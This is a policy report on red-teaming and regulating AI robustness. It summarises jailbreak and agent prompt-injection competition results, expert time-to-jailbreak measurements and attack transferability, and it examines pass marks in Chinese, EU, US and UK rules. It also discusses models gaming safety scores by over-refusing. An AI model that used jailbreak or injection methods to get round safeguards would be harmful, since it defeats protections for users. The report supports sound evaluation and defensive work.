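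The best-protected chatbots of 2026 resist attacks much better than the defences from 2025 did, but they too are weakest against adaptive attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and adaptive attacks caused most of the failures. An extended version, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), adds a third model and counts an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI graders agree. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

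### A public competition to break AI agents

The largest set of results on agents comes from a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical assistant with access to patient records. They tried to make the agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing private information or taking a forbidden action.

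Attackers made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or around 3.4 percent, succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour tested, even though the average success rate might look tolerable. Prompt injections succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. The models broke their rules on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and most came close to 100 percent with ten. Similarly, if each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Because the organisers had picked attacks that already worked on some model, the replay shows what someone with a good collection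 of attacks can do rather than what a beginner can.

Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, particularly those from the same developer. Attacks that broke the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that ten products built on related models will fail independently, because one attack may work on all of them.

Newer models do much better against known prompt injections. In OpenAI's test of attacks hidden in data from connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000. A second test used stronger attacks, aimed at web search and at the outside functions a model can call. GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 on that test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910, so the newer model's perfect score did not hold against stronger attacks. In August 2026 OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to discover new attacks.

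### How long experts need

If experts can eventually break every system, a pass-or-fail test doesn't show how much harder some systems are to break than others. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* records how long expert red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak, which measures part of the resources an attack requires. The Institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. Breaking the first took 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, about 40 times the effort.

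The Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then, so both models would have failed a test that lasted a full working day. In a one-hour test, the second model would have passed and the first would have failed.

A single measure of robustness per model isn't enough, however. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have put most of their effort into a few dangers, so a model with excellent protection against bioweapons misuse can have nearly none against other misuse. More capable models don't reliably have better safeguards either. Across the models in the agent competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

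The Decoder reported that in 2026 the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The earlier test took seven hours for biological misuse, but the difference doesn't show that safeguards got worse, since the Institute had usually found biological misuse much harder to unlock than other kinds.

The number of hours experts need to find an attack depends on the skill and luck of a small team. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a comparable attack. But if a jailbreak leaks, then until the provider blocks it, other people may need only a few minutes to use it.

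### What a robustness certificate guarantees

For some systems, mathematicians can do better than testing. A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit will alter a model's answer to a particular input. For an image classifier, it has the form

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original image, f(x) is the label the model gives it, δ is the attacker's change, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change and ε is the largest size covered. The proof holds for every possible attack within the limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

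Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain certificates. The program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the original image can't change that label. Because the program tests only a random sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, not with certainty.

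The limit ε is usually small. A standard test for image models lets an attacker shift each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which people can barely see. A certificate for changes of that size would not cover a sticker on a stop sign, which changes a small part of the picture by much more. A certificate also applies only to the images someone has certified, and a car's camera will capture new ones every day. It doesn't show that the original label was correct, and it doesn't protect against poisoned training data or theft of the model. The proof can also be wrong if the software that produced it has errors. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verification programs.

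Certificates are harder to apply to chatbots because an attacker can reword a request completely and keep its meaning, so a limit on the size of the change excludes many realistic attacks. Nasr and colleagues contrast language-model defences with cryptography, where security definitions cover every attacker with a given amount of computing power. The evidence for the 12 defences they broke had come from experiments.

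### What ordinary tests are still needed for

Most users never attack a system, so its average behavior matters to them. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce forbidden sexual content in 0.07 percent of replies, up from 0.05 percent for the previous model, and that forbidden responses on mental health would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. A test of the worst case could easily miss such shifts, since a skilled attacker might get forbidden content out of both models. Ordinary tests are also the right way to measure accuracy, which matters because a medical system that withstands every attack is still dangerous if it often misreads scans.

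Security measures can also make a system less useful, and only tests with legitimate requests can measure how much. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they hinder some legitimate users. When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. If one request in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest, it blocks about 100 legitimate requests for every malicious one it could catch.

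*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends always publishing performance under attack together with performance under normal conditions. Otherwise a developer can improve its security score just by making the model refuse more requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones.

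After a repair, the developer has to check that the old attack now fails and the rest of the system still works. Fixed tests suit this job because the developer knows what to look for, but they have to run on the version the public will use. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. According to The Decoder, the Institute could not verify how well the final version resisted attack because of a configuration problem in the system OpenAI had deployed.

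## Writing an attack test and a pass mark into a rule

If a rule only requires a company to "test for resistance to attack", the company can comply by having an inexperienced employee spend an afternoon typing offensive questions into a chatbot. The developer will usually decide whatever the rule leaves open, so to prevent such weak tests, regulators have to specify what harm the attacker seeks, what the attacker knows and can access, how large the attacker's budget is, who does the testing, what counts as passing, and when a system needs a new test.

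China has set numbers for several of these choices. TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, published them in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on that work, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 as GB/T 45654-2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the procedure providers use to file those services with the authorities.

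### The harm the attacker seeks

Regulators can name particular harms to test for or ask testers to look for anything dangerous. An overview from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, favours a prioritised list of high-risk outcomes for independent testers to work through. Testers then know what to look for, and a regulator can compare systems. However, developers concentrate on the listed harms and may leave a model far easier to misuse in other ways.

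The State Administration for Market Regulation lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination by age or region, and infringement of copyright. None of them mentions help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, although broad entries such as endangering national security could cover both. TC260 did give providers a general instruction in 2024 to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons.

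Regulators also need to define what counts as a successful attack. A single sexual image of a child is itself the harm, so one output should count. Someone planning a biological attack needs many correct answers, so a better measure is a universal jailbreak, which works across many questions. If any mildly improper sentence counted, every system would fail and the results would not help identify serious weaknesses.

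### What the attacker knows and can reach

In the cheapest test, the tester gets only an ordinary account. Most attackers start this way, so any weakness the tester finds is real. But testers have days or weeks, while attackers have as long as the product stays on sale. Some attackers will also learn how the safeguards work from a leak or a former employee. Describing the filters to testers can make up for some of the missing time. In the experiments on 12 published defences, attackers broke a hidden check more often when they knew how it worked.

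Testers with full access can also cause failures that no outsider could reproduce, and a developer could fairly object if one of these blocked a product launch. It makes sense to match the tester's access to how the developer releases the system. For an open-weight model, a test that forbids fine-tuning would leave out something that anyone who downloads the model can do. For an agent, testers need to plant hostile text in the web pages and files it reads, because typing questions into the chat window tests for jailbreaks but not for prompt injection.

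The tester also needs to know which version to attack. The State Administration for Market Regulation applies its main pass mark to what the model itself produces, before any other processing. This stops a developer from hiding a badly trained model behind a good filter, but it doesn't measure the product that the public uses. The standard requires continuous monitoring for injection attacks and other malicious inputs. An assessor checks whether the provider has a monitoring system, a plan for detecting attacks, and logs, but nobody has to launch an attack.

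### How large an attacker budget to assume

A workable budget clause might give four experienced red-teamers 40 hours each, $5,000 worth of computing power, a description of the filters and as many accounts as they want. These numbers are illustrative, but each affects the result.

When a rule states the attack budget, a clean result shows how much effort the system withstood. Regulators can also require a larger budget where the potential harm is worse. A few hours of resistance may be enough for a shop's customer-service assistant, whose worst failure is an unauthorised discount, but not for a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

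However, an attack budget written into a statute will represent a weaker attacker every year, because a search that takes a specialist a week may take a program an hour once somebody has automated it. Regulators can avoid this by putting the figure in guidance that they revise regularly and by requiring testers to use the best attack tools available at the time. Restrictions on testers can also make the test too easy to pass. If testers get only one account, the developer can pass by banning it quickly, whereas a real attacker would open another.

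EU lawmakers have come close to describing an attacker's budget in words. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Its recitals, which guide interpretation of the law, state that providers must consider "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". This description clearly covers rewording a request and probably excludes rebuilding the model. A court could decide either way about a user who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for an afternoon.

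### Who tests

Developers know their own systems best, can test them long before anyone else has access, and lose money if the systems fail. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* criticizes companies for advertising the safety of their systems based on internal red-teaming that neither governments nor independent researchers can validate.

Under TC260's 2024 document, a provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and the provider submits the assessment report when it files its service. A provider that does its own assessment writes the questions, runs the test and grades the answers.

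Hired firms are more independent, and IAPP recommends them, but a firm chosen and paid by its client has a reason to search less thoroughly. A weak team may also honestly report that it found no weaknesses because it missed them. IAPP therefore wants accreditation for red-teamers. A regulator could test each firm's skill by giving it a system with known weaknesses and seeing how many it finds. The regulator could also assign firms to developers, so that firms couldn't win more business by being lenient.

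Government testers have no client to please and may know classified details about weapons that private firms don't. But there are few of them, so testing every product before release would create a long queue. Public competitions bring in hundreds of attackers, who can find weaknesses that an automated search misses. However, no regulator can invite the public to extract bomb-making instructions or abusive images from an unreleased model, and a participant may keep the best jailbreak for later use.

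### A pass mark based on refusals

The simplest pass mark is the share of harmful questions a model refuses. Under the test methods in GB/T 45654-2025, providers build three sets of questions and update them at least once a month. The first set has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 it should answer. The sets must cover every language and medium the service supports, such as text, images and audio.

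| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The 90 percent mark is in the main text of the standard. The two refusal marks and the minimum sizes of the question sets are in an appendix labelled "for reference". The standard's American translators also consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete.

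A test like this is inexpensive to run, and a regulator can repeat it. The most obvious way to game it is to build a model that refuses everything, but that model would score 100 percent on the harmful questions and fail on the harmless ones in the third set. However, the harmless questions need only cover topics such as China's political system, culture and history, along with gender, age, occupation and health, so a model could refuse all legitimate questions about computer security and still pass.

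An overall percentage can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The questions a model should refuse must cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Suppose 20 questions in a set of 500 are about terrorism, and the model answers all of them but refuses everything else. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of the terrorism questions, so the model would refuse about 96 percent of the sample and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would need more than 20 questions per risk to be reliable.

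Even if failures are spread evenly, 95 percent is a low mark against someone who keeps trying. Each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 percent. Limits on attempts therefore matter as much as the refusal rate. TC260 told providers in 2024 to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. With five attempts the chance of success falls to about 23 percent, at least until the attacker opens another account. The 2025 standard keeps the principle but lets providers choose the number.

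These calculations probably overstate the model's resistance to attacks, because they treat the questions as if they were attacks. The State Administration for Market Regulation prescribes topics, languages and media for the question sets, but doesn't require anyone to disguise a harmful request. IAPP thought that comprehensive testing under the 2024 document would probably need some form of red-teaming, but a provider could still reach the required percentages with plainly worded questions.

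The standard sensibly suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. But its instructions for building the test sets don't require developers to leave out questions used in training. A model can then do well on the questions it was trained on and badly on slightly different ones. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ from the old ones. A regulator that wanted to know how well the training carried over would keep its own secret set of questions and replace any that leaked.

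### A pass mark based on failed attacks

Another option is to let a system pass if competent attackers with a stated budget can't break it. This test comes much closer to what regulators want to know, but each trial costs far more than asking a question from a list, so there will be few trials.

Suppose ten expert teams attack a system independently, each with the same budget, and none succeeds. If q is the true chance that such a campaign succeeds, the chance that all ten fail is (1 − q)¹⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

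q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten clean campaigns are therefore consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true attack success rate of up to about 26 percent. To bring that limit down to 5 percent, the regulator would need 59 clean campaigns. At 160 hours per campaign (four people working 40 hours each), that comes to 9,440 hours of expert work. Teams that share methods or read the same research aren't fully independent, so even 59 may be too few.

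Luck also decides many results. A system that a team can break in 10 percent of campaigns has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten campaigns. If its developer may run three sets of ten and submit the best, the chance of having a set with no breaks rises to about 72 percent, without any improvement to the system. A regulator should therefore require developers to register every campaign in advance and report all of them.

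The budget also has to reflect what is technically possible. A rule that required systems to withstand several weeks of expert attack could have barred from the market every system the UK AI Security Institute had tested by December 2025. Some people would welcome that result, but legislators should choose it openly rather than through a number in a technical annex. A less drastic rule would set a minimum time to the first successful attack for each kind of harm and require testers to record how long that attack took.

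### A documented argument without a number

The EU's ban on generators of sexual images has no numerical pass mark. For systems not intended to produce such images, the test is whether a forbidden image is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and whether the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The provider therefore has to use evidence to argue that its safeguards are adequate for its particular system. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is supposed to give more detail on cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

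An argument can include evidence that a single test score leaves out. A provider might show that its filter stops most harmful requests, that it detects repeated attempts within minutes, and that it bans the accounts responsible. A small company with a narrow image editor can make a different case from a company with a general chatbot. With an argument, there is also no published set of test questions for providers to train their systems on.

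But a developer can write a convincing argument for a badly protected system. A reviewer without the skills to attack the 12 broken defences might have believed their developers' reports. "State of the art" is a weak requirement if the whole industry's defences are poor. Two reviewers can also read the same file and reach different conclusions, which slows enforcement and gives large companies with good lawyers an advantage.

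| Pass mark | What a pass establishes | Easiest way to abuse it | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on a question set | The average response to known kinds of request | Training on the questions | Routine checks of many products |
| No success within a stated budget | That particular attackers failed | Hiring weak testers or repeating the test | A few systems with severe potential harms |
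| Documented argument | That a reviewer found the evidence convincing | Leaving out unfavourable evidence | Unusual systems and combinations of safeguards |

The methods work better together. A regulator could use an inexpensive question set to reject carelessly built products and reserve expert campaigns for the most dangerous capabilities. It could then require the developer to explain why the results apply to the version on sale. The explanation should state the budget and include the successful attacks, because a reviewer has little to examine in a file that contains only clean tests.

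### When a system needs a new test

A fixed schedule, such as one test a year, is easy to plan and enforce, but it can leave a product untested for eleven months after a major change. Tying the test to changes in the product avoids this but can lead to disputes over which changes matter. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires a new assessment after "important" updates but doesn't define "important" in its section on updates. A developer could avoid testing a large update by splitting it into several small ones.

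Changes outside the model can matter just as much. Giving a question-answering assistant the ability to send e-mail changes what an attacker can do with it, even if its weights stay the same. A newly published jailbreak can also invalidate a test the system passed a month earlier. A better rule would set a maximum interval between tests and also require a retest after specific events, such as a new model, a new tool or permission, a weakened safeguard, or an attack that works on a similar product.

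Running a full expert red-teaming campaign after every change would cost too much and might discourage developers from releasing fixes. For a small fix, the developer can rerun the known attacks and give red-teamers a short time to find variations.

### Testing as a legal defence

Companies have a legal reason not to look for weaknesses. If they find one and fail to fix it, their own report can become evidence against them. Legislators can offset this by giving some protection from liability to companies that test.

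Colorado's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act would have let companies use adversarial testing or red-teaming to help show compliance for high-risk systems, according to IAPP. The provision never came into force. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the law's repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law covers automated technology used for consequential decisions about people.

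The replacement has no such defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* considers the loss less significant than it appears, because the legislature also removed the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, so companies have less to defend against. The privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticises the removal of safety and testing requirements. The old law was an imperfect model for a regulator concerned with attacks anyway, because it mainly addressed discrimination.

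Texas has a defence of this kind. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars courts from holding a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". A violation that a court considers impossible to cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

The Texas defence sets no minimum quality for the test, and its wording requires a company to discover the violation but not to repair it. A separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. The defence may rarely matter, though, because most of the law's prohibitions on private companies concern intent, such as developing a system to encourage crime, and a company usually knows its own intent without testing. The law also protects a defendant when someone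 else uses its system in a prohibited way, which removes much of the pressure to prevent misuse by customers.

A better-designed defence would require companies to run a test with a stated budget, make repairs promptly and keep a record of both. It would reduce the penalty instead of cancelling it, so companies would still gain by preventing the violation.

### Protecting the testers

People who test AI systems can break the law by doing so. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts getting around technical locks, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Copyright Office and the Department of Justice confirmed a gap in protection for AI research, but that the Office granted no exemption. The copyright law's safe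 harbours are for security research, so a researcher who breaks encryption to study something else, such as bias, probably can't use them.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation, according to Stanford HAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies voluntarily promise not to penalise good-faith research on their models, even if it exposes the companies to criticism. Researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

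Even a company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts or limit their requests, and a tester who sends hundreds of jailbreaks looks like an attacker. AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* therefore proposes a technical safe harbour as well as a legal one, to protect research from such measures. A provider has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are arriving, whereas a court can judge afterwards whether someone acted in good faith. The spies who used Claude Code had posed as security testers, so providers have good reason to check credentials before they grant an exception.

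SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026) reports that in January 2026 HackerOne, a company that organises security testing by outside hackers, launched a framework that authorises good-faith AI research and offers researchers legal protection. The framework can protect them only from the companies that adopt it, and it can't waive criminal law.

Criminal law is the main obstacle to testing for sexual images, because a successful test may produce an image that is illegal to make or possess. Recital 13 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 says the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent red-teaming and evaluation that assess whether a system complies with it. This applies where national law recognises a defence for acts that are not "without right", so testers still have to check the law of the country where the work takes place. The recital doesn't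 mention non-consensual images of adults, but testers can avoid most of the legal problem there by using pictures of people who have consented.

The United Kingdom plans to authorise particular testers. The Home Office explains in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law blocks companies from testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they try. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets ministers create a defence to a list of offences for people they authorise to test technology. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers are not protected until ministers make regulations, Parliament approves them and the testers receive authorisation.

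The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees, withdraw the authorisation, and make breaching the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. These controls make it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher. They could also exclude a university group that can't afford the fees or wait for approval. A company that wants to test a fix the same day will need an authorisation that already covers it.

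The scheme permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can produce may never apply. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners want the government to do more.

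## Rules that require AI products to resist attack

A company can test a product, find it easy to attack and sell it anyway, unless the law also requires the product to be secure. Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets that requirement for high-risk AI systems and covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15, as shown on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers can meet this requirement through, for instance, backups or a plan for failing safely. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool that learns from the careers of the people it recommended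 could develop one, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

Paragraph 5 covers attacks by "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". The last item is odd because a flaw is a weakness rather than a type of attack.

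The two paragraphs also require different levels of effort. Resilience to accidents must be as high as possible, while security measures need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Read literally, the text requires providers to do more against accidental faults than against deliberate attacks, which legislators probably didn't intend. Under paragraph 2, the Commission is to encourage ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but the paragraph doesn't mention cybersecurity by name.

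### Ambiguities in the wording

An exam-grading system might misread a smudged answer sheet. Paragraph 4 covers the failure if rain caused the smudge, and paragraph 5 covers it if a student made the marks to fool the scanner, though an engineer would fix the same weakness in both cases.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck find that this split between accidental and intentional causes conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019. Under that law, a cyber threat can be any event that could damage a system, intentional or not. If a standards committee used that definition, its standard on attacks would also cover accidents. The split is also hard to apply when the cause is unknown. For example, a provider may never learn whether a batch of training images was mislabelled through sabotage or a contractor's carelessness.

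Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act regulates systems, whereas most machine-learning research on robustness studies models. A system includes the filters, databases and user interface around the model. A filter may stop an attack that works on the bare model, and a database connection may allow an attack that tests of the model alone wouldn't cover. A provider of a high-risk system therefore can't prove that its product complies just by citing a test of the bare model.

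The Act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but defines neither word. Consistency could mean that the same input always gets the same answer, that accuracy doesn't drift over the years, or that the system works equally well for different groups of people. The meaning of "lifecycle" matters more for security, because attackers keep inventing new methods after a product goes on sale. If the lifecycle lasts as long as anyone uses the system, a provider may have to defend a ten-year-old product against attacks that nobody knew about when it was designed. If the lifecycle ends when the provider withdraws support, customers may be left with a product that is no longer safe to use.

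### A customer who jailbreaks the product

A recruitment agency pays for an AI system that screens CVs. The system is supposed to refuse to guess applicants' ethnicity, but a recruiter there finds a jailbreak that makes it guess. The recruiter has altered the system's output by exploiting a weakness, so the case fits most of paragraph 5. It is uncertain whether someone with a paid account is an unauthorised third party.

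On a narrow reading, a third party is someone outside the relationship between provider and customer. That would exclude the agency, which has a contract, and the recruiter, who works for the agency. The Act also deals with misuse by customers in other ways, by requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse and deployers to follow the instructions for use.

On a broader reading, permission applies to particular acts. A bank clerk may log in to the payments system but has no authority to send money to a private account. The recruiter's subscription covers screening CVs but not defeating the safeguards. This reading gives "unauthorised" a sensible meaning, but it requires taking "third party" more broadly than its ordinary sense.

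The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity offers some support for treating jailbreaks as a cybersecurity issue. Its definition of cybersecurity, taken from a recital of the Act, refers to "malicious third parties", which emphasizes intent but leaves the recruiter's status unclear. Its definition of "direct prompt injection" is more useful. It describes an attack in which someone types crafted instructions into a system to make it behave contrary to its intended use, which covers many jailbreaks whether or not the attacker has an account. Nolte and colleagues also consider jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness.

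Even if a court adopted the narrow reading, paragraph 4 might apply, since it covers faults that arise from interaction with people. Whether an attacker counts as a third party could also depend on who they are. If a loan applicant jailbreaks the AI assistant that a bank uses to assess applications, the applicant has no contract with the assistant's provider and is much easier to classify as a third party.

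The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the recruiter and a stranger who steals the recruiter's password can exploit the same weakness, and a provider can rarely build a safeguard that works against only one of them. But only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct, so a careful provider will treat jailbreaks by customers as covered.

### Later dates and older systems

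The 2026 amendment postponed Article 15 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as hiring. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028. The European Union says in the recitals that it postponed the rules mainly because the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that have to supervise the rules were late. The legislators believed that applying the rules on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

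The draft cybersecurity standard was due out for comment by 27 August 2025 but did not appear until 7 May 2026. If the August 2026 deadline for compliance had stayed, companies would have had to work out for themselves what "appropriate" security meant. But the postponement leaves job applicants and borrowers without the protection for another 16 months, although the systems that assess them can already be attacked. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again.

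Many systems will be exempt from Article 15 for longer. Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model went on sale before then. If a company sells its first CV-screening system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

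This spares companies from redesigning products they built under older rules. But an old system would stay outside Article 15 even if a new attack were discovered in 2029, and a thorough redesign to stop the attack might bring it under the article. Providers could therefore prefer a series of small patches to a proper repair. The Commission could reduce this problem by clarifying in guidance that security fixes alone don't count as significant changes.

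The amendment also exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit how Article 15 applies where the law covering the product already gives equal or better protection. It must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

### The draft standard for AI cybersecurity

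The document that is supposed to turn paragraph 5 into engineering work is CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft from two of the EU's recognised standards bodies. Its steps run from the particular product to the evidence that the product is secure:

1. The provider describes the circumstances: where and how the system operates, and which assets, such as training data or model weights, need protection.
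2. The provider looks for vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that somebody could exploit.
3. It identifies threats, meaning the attacks that could exploit them.
4. It determines the risks by combining the probability of harm with its severity, and decides which risks are acceptable.
5. It selects measures, tests them and documents the result.

The draft requires providers to connect each security measure to a threat and a vulnerability, so they can't choose products just because they are fashionable. It doesn't create a separate risk management system, and its results are meant to feed into the provider's general risk management. The standard for general risk management was also still under development in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

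The part on measures follows Article 15 closely. It has a section for each of the five classes (data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks or evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws), and each section separates measures for prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. Detection identifies attacks and attempted attacks. Control limits the consequences so the system can keep operating at an acceptable level of risk. The separation is useful because a provider that relies entirely on prevention has no plan if prevention fails.

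CEN and CENELEC define a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation "that is exploited" to compromise the system. They add in a note that flaws exist independently of attacks. The note is the better rule, because under the definition alone, a known weakness that nobody has yet exploited might not count as a flaw.

The draft has about eleven pages on the five classes and about one, in a separate section, on threats to generative AI, including language models. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but the proportions reflect the older research on image classifiers and other predictive systems, so makers of systems based on language models will get less detailed help.

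The draft covers testing for resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, as well as red-teaming that combines several kinds of attack. It also addresses what testers should assume about an attacker's knowledge and which events in a product's life call for a test. The section on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for pass marks suited to each kind of high-risk system, from exam grading to credit scoring. Providers will probably have to decide largely for themselves whether to judge a product by a refusal rate, a failed attack or a documented argument.

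Under the draft's guiding principles, providers that can't reasonably use a particular technique may choose another measure if they justify it in their technical documentation. They also state that no measures can guarantee security against every attack. Both principles are realistic, given how quickly adaptive attacks broke published defences. But the first lets a provider avoid an expensive measure by writing a justification, so its effect depends on how well reviewers check those justifications.

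The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves stolen passwords and unpatched servers to conventional security standards. A provider could therefore follow the draft completely and still have its model weights stolen in an ordinary network breach.

### Where the draft stands

The enquiry, in which national standards bodies and the public could comment, closed in July 2026. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), accepted comments until 15 July. As of early December, the standard has not been published, but publication is forecast for 12 January 2027.

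CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure to speed up work on the AI Act. If the result of an enquiry is positive, they skip the usual formal vote and leave the comments they received for the next version. This could save months, but the first edition may be published with a serious gap that a reviewer had already found in the draft in June 2026.

Providers gain a presumption of conformity only when the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, not when the standard is published. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* reports that the Commission announced the first citation for the AI Act on 19 October 2026. It was for EN 18286, a quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its work, not how a product should withstand attack. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates that standard's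 adoption to 12 July and its entry into force to 14 October, about three months later. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long, providers will have it around April 2027, more than seven months before the first deadline.

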